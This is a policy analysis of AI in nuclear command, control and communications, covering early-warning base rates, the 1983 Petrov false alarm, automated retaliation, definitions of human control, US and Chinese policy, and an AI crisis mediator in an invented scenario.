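The stand-down agreement would return some nuclear forces to normal alert, and an AI's mistake in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could do more harm than a mistake anywhere else in the crisis. Experts at a February 2026 meeting, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), said that AI is already part of the American NC3 system. They thought it pointless to argue for or against "AI in NC3" as a whole, because a program that predicts when a missile part will wear out has little in common with one that advises a president to launch.

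### Where AI could enter the system

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His article for the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the five functions of American nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. AI could contribute to all five.

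| Point of entry | What AI might do | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict when a part will fail | A missile or radio breaks down, and engineers find the fault by inspecting it |
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data and flag a launch | Leaders believe in an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Communications | Route messages around damaged links | An order arrives late, or a forged one looks genuine |
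| Planning | Draft strike plans and predict the enemy's reply | A wrong assumption reaches the president as a ready-made option |
| Advice to the leader | Judge the enemy's intentions and recommend a response | The leader follows bad advice with only minutes to check it |
| Launch | Fire weapons without a further human decision | Nobody can correct the mistake |

The risk of using AI near nuclear decisions depends mostly on how long people have to notice an error and whether they can undo it. Using AI in planning is more dangerous than it looks, because staff may have months to check a plan but the president may have minutes to choose among its options. Using it in communications could raise or lower the risk. A network that repairs itself should make leaders less afraid of losing contact with their forces, and so less hurried, but it also gives an intruder more software to attack.

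A harmless use can also grow into a dangerous one. Suppose the military installs a program to sort messages at a command centre. A year later the program also ranks them by urgency, and then an officer asks it to summarise the top ten for the president. No one decided to give AI a role in nuclear decisions, yet its output now determines what the president reads first. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks" to prevent this, under which each move to a riskier function would need new review, testing and authorisation.

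AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it is kept out of NC3. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. This fear would be stronger in Beijing because China has far fewer warheads than the United States.

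### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer near Moscow reported with "high reliability" that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, telephoned his commanders and told them the alarm was false.

Petrov doubted the alarm but was not certain it was false. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, not a handful. He also doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today). But radar could have detected missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar signal was weaker evidence when he had to decide than it became later. He was right that the alarm was false; sunlight and clouds had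 triggered it.

Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, repeats this account and says that Petrov did not report an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees. He told Korducki that the alert went up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. According to Podvig, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order, and Soviet forces would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

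Podvig is more convincing about Petrov's powers, since he describes how the system worked. It is harder to know whether frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier, and in November the Kremlin misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for an attack. Podvig himself thinks Petrov showed courage, because the Soviet military was very proud of its computerised warning system and Petrov told his superiors it was wrong.

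If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union's willingness to wait for explosions offered more protection than any one officer did, though people often cite the case as proof that a human must check the machine. That protection is weaker today. The United States keeps the option of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land, and the Pentagon believes China is developing a similar option.

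### How far to believe an alarm

Nuclear warning systems have the same weakness as the ship-defence hub in the Hoover Institution's game: when attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

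*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack at each check is 1 in 10,000, a million checks would include about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have only a 9 percent chance of being real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, a million checks would produce about 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, and an alarm would have a 91 percent chance of being real.

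The last column of the table adds a radar that detects nothing. The radar has the same error rates as the satellites, and its errors are independent of theirs.

| Chance of attack beforehand | After the satellite alarm | After the radar then sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

Waiting for the radar is therefore extremely valuable, but the wait uses up minutes of a missile's flight.

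An AI can affect the result as much by changing *p*, the president's prior estimate of the chance of an attack, as by changing the sensors. Suppose an AI adviser reads intercepted messages and ship movements and persuades the president that this chance is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. The chance that the next alarm is real then rises from 9 to 91 percent, even though the sensors are unchanged. Getting the same increase from better sensors would require cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. Yet nobody would classify the adviser as part of the warning system, and its developers might never have tested it to nuclear standards.

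The higher estimate may be correct, since crises do make attacks more likely. Leaders go wrong if they count the same evidence twice. For example, the adviser's estimate of a 9 percent chance of attack may already account for the satellite alarm. An official who mistakes it for the estimate before the alarm, and then adjusts for the alarm again, will arrive at 99 percent. Any AI that estimates an enemy's intentions should therefore list the evidence it has used, and warning officers should report what the sensors show without first seeing the AI's estimate.

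### Too few crises to learn from

The error rates in the example are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a system's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, engineers would need about 3,000 independent tests with no false alarms. Those tests would also have to resemble a crisis. Messmer argues that AI is weakest in nuclear crises because so few have occurred and each depended on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A model trained on peacetime data or other kinds of crisis could misread the signals.

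Her objection applies much more to judging intentions than to detecting missiles. Engineers can train software to recognise a rocket's heat using satellite recordings of many missile tests and space launches. There is no comparable record of what a Chinese leader does after losing a nuclear submarine. Messmer also thinks faster analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to decide.

Shanahan accepts that AI could be stabilising in some contexts, but he expects the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or reducing human involvement in them, to outweigh the benefits. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) includes both statements, which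 conflict more over speed than over who decides. One expert at the February meeting argued that delay itself can calm a nuclear crisis, because human diplomacy moves slowly and with more restraint.

Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would never let AI choose military action or targets, but he wants it to predict how an enemy would react. In his example, American forces are considering a conventional attack that would destroy a Chinese naval base on Hainan. The model gives a 68 percent chance that China will respond with large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that it will do nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

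Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. This is reasonable, since human strategists have no record of accurate nuclear forecasts either. But nuclear forecasts are even harder to check than estimates about a collision at sea, because nobody has attacked a naval base on Chinese soil since China acquired nuclear weapons in 1964. A commander who chose a different attack because the model put its nuclear risk at 8 percent instead of 12 might be relying on random error in the estimates.

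The danger is greater in Peters's other example, where a president has ordered a nuclear strike and the commander asks the model which version of the strike is most likely to end the war. A precise percentage could make a limited nuclear war look manageable when nobody knows whether it is. The model would be more useful for finding reactions that planners had overlooked, such as China mistaking the attack on Hainan for an attempt to destroy its missile submarines there. Planners can check such a warning by reasoning about it, even if they can't trust the model's probabilities.

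### Threats that nobody can take back

Almost everyone in this debate opposes letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but a government might gain from it. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that automation could make such threats more credible, because a leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down. Its survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public supported this argument in a scenario about a Russian invasion of Estonia.

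Supporters of automatic retaliation usually want it for defence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand", a system that would strike back even if an attack on Washington had killed the country's leaders. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an aggressor could also use automation. Russia might invade Estonia or Poland and threaten automatic nuclear use if NATO intervened. China could in principle make a similar threat over Taiwan, though doing so would contradict its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

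Survey respondents have not had to risk their country's safety on a judgment about whether the system exists. A rival would need proof that the system was switched on and that the leader could not stop it, and no government would want to reveal that much about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If the leader could secretly switch the system off, the threat would be no stronger than without it.

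A genuine system would also expose its owner to its errors. If it relied on the sensor in the example and checked once a day, it would have about a 3 percent chance of launching on a false alarm within a month. Schwartz and Horowitz's work is therefore a reason to want a ban that both sides can verify, because without one each might be tempted to automate launches or suspect that the other had.

### What "human control" rules out

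A rule that humans must control nuclear weapons forbids a machine from launching them by itself. It doesn't necessarily forbid an AI from raising the alarm, estimating the enemy's intentions, drafting the options, recommending one and preparing the order. If the president approves the order a few minutes later, a human has formally made the decision.

The usual terms for human control over AI differ in how much they require. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. "Meaningful human control" generally implies that the person also has enough information, time and authority to refuse. But governments have not agreed on definitions of any of these terms, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025).

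An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and after detection, checks and a conference call, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes it even harder to reject an AI's recommendation in that time. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had human operators.

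A stricter rule would test whether the people in the system can reject false alarms. Instructors could feed some to an early-warning crew during drills and count how many it rejects. A crew that approved every alarm would satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule but add no protection. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the whole team of people and AI under realistic conditions, not just the model. Officers would also need to see the raw sensor data and practise working without the AI so that they have a basis for rejecting an alarm.

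For Qi, the hardest problem is that AI is used at many points in large systems of people and machines, so controlling "the button" is not enough. A promise about the final decision does not cover AI's use at the other points.

### American law and policy

The main American law on AI in nuclear decisions is the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. It declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who turns a key on an AI's recommendation satisfies that principle. The section does not limit the use of AI in warning or advice, require tests or set penalties. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) complained that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain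 AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is fair if a statement of principle does not count as guidance.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made a broader promise, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" covers warning and advice, the stages at which an AI could shift a leader's beliefs.

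For autonomous weapons in general, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person can meet this requirement without manual control, by judging the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself. Officials can waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need, though the 2026 defence act requires them to tell Congress within 30 days.

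The rules are now changing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would ban autonomous systems and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The House committee's version was less specific, and in the summer it was still uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

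The Senate ban would settle the easiest question, but a provision in the House bill would cover more of what AI might do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the provision would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. If those guidelines applied to nuclear planning, they would cover the adviser in the false-alarm example.

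### What China has said

Beijing has said repeatedly in public that humans should control nuclear weapons, including in the 2024 statement with Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* stresses that this statement was not a formal agreement. In its position paper on military AI, China asks countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and avoid an arms race, and says it wants to negotiate rules through the United Nations. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should stay under human control.

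China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran, according to AsiaOne. The same report cites Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who sees signs that the US and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

China has published nothing that shows how AI fits into its nuclear command, control and communications. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the United States, all endorse human oversight and see value in AI for early warning and decision support. It is unclear how far they agree on what a human in the loop means. Nothing the Chinese or US government has said would rule out an AI that advised its leader to launch nuclear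 weapons.

### Should a mediator have a link to NC3?

On day 6 of the invented crisis, after both governments have raised their alert levels, an AI mediator might calm them by passing on accurate information about each other's alerts. Washington might explain that its bombers had moved to other airfields for safety and were not carrying nuclear weapons. Beijing might say that its mobile missiles had left their bases to hide and that their crews had no orders to prepare for launch.

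If such messages lowered each side's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, leaders would judge a false alarm the next morning 50 percent likely to be real instead of 91 percent. They would then have a much better reason to wait for the radar. If the mediator could also read alert levels directly from each side's NC3, it could update the other side within seconds without relying on officials to tell the truth.

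But a government planning a first strike would send the same reassurance. If a false message lowered the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the victim would think the alarm from the real attack was only 9 percent likely to be genuine. A direct connection would not solve this, because the attacker could feed it false data.

Reassurance is more believable when the other side can check it, for instance by photographing bombers parked in the open. But weapons that are easy to check are often easy to destroy. China's mobile missiles survive partly because American forces can't find them, so Beijing could not reveal their locations to prove they were standing down without making them vulnerable. Even a truthful report that a unit was on low alert would help an attacker decide where to strike first.

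A live link would also give hackers a route into NC3 or, if it carried data only outwards, a chance to corrupt that data. If the equipment behaved strangely, it would be hard to explain to the other side. A frozen update could look like the beginning of an attack, so an ordinary software fault in the mediator could cause alarm during a crisis. Each government would also have to assume that the traffic could reveal its forces' reaction times to its rival.

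The arguments for complete electronic separation are stronger. Governments could still exchange messages about alerts. Two officers could sign a short statement, as for any grave message, and someone could type it into the mediator on a machine with no connection to NC3. The mediator would translate it, list which parts satellites could confirm, and deliver it to the other government's leaders. It should never send anything to warning crews or their software. The crews would judge the sensor data independently, and leaders would combine that evidence with the statement once.

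Qi proposes a similarly narrow channel for incidents involving AI. It would establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without assigning blame. Each government would fill in a brief form giving the time, the sector affected, its confidence about the source, any signs of deception, and what it had done to contain the problem. On day 5, the form would give both capitals something to say about the failed Chinese network. Beijing might leave the sector field blank, since naming it could reveal that the network carried nuclear orders. The mediator should accept a blank field and tell Washington not to guess what it means.

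Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' crisis protocols and exercises. Practice would matter because a typed message could take ten minutes or more to write, approve and translate. That is fast enough on day 6, while both sides are wondering what an alert means, but would be too slow once a satellite had detected missiles in the air. At that point, leaders should rely on their own sensors and a direct line to the other capital.
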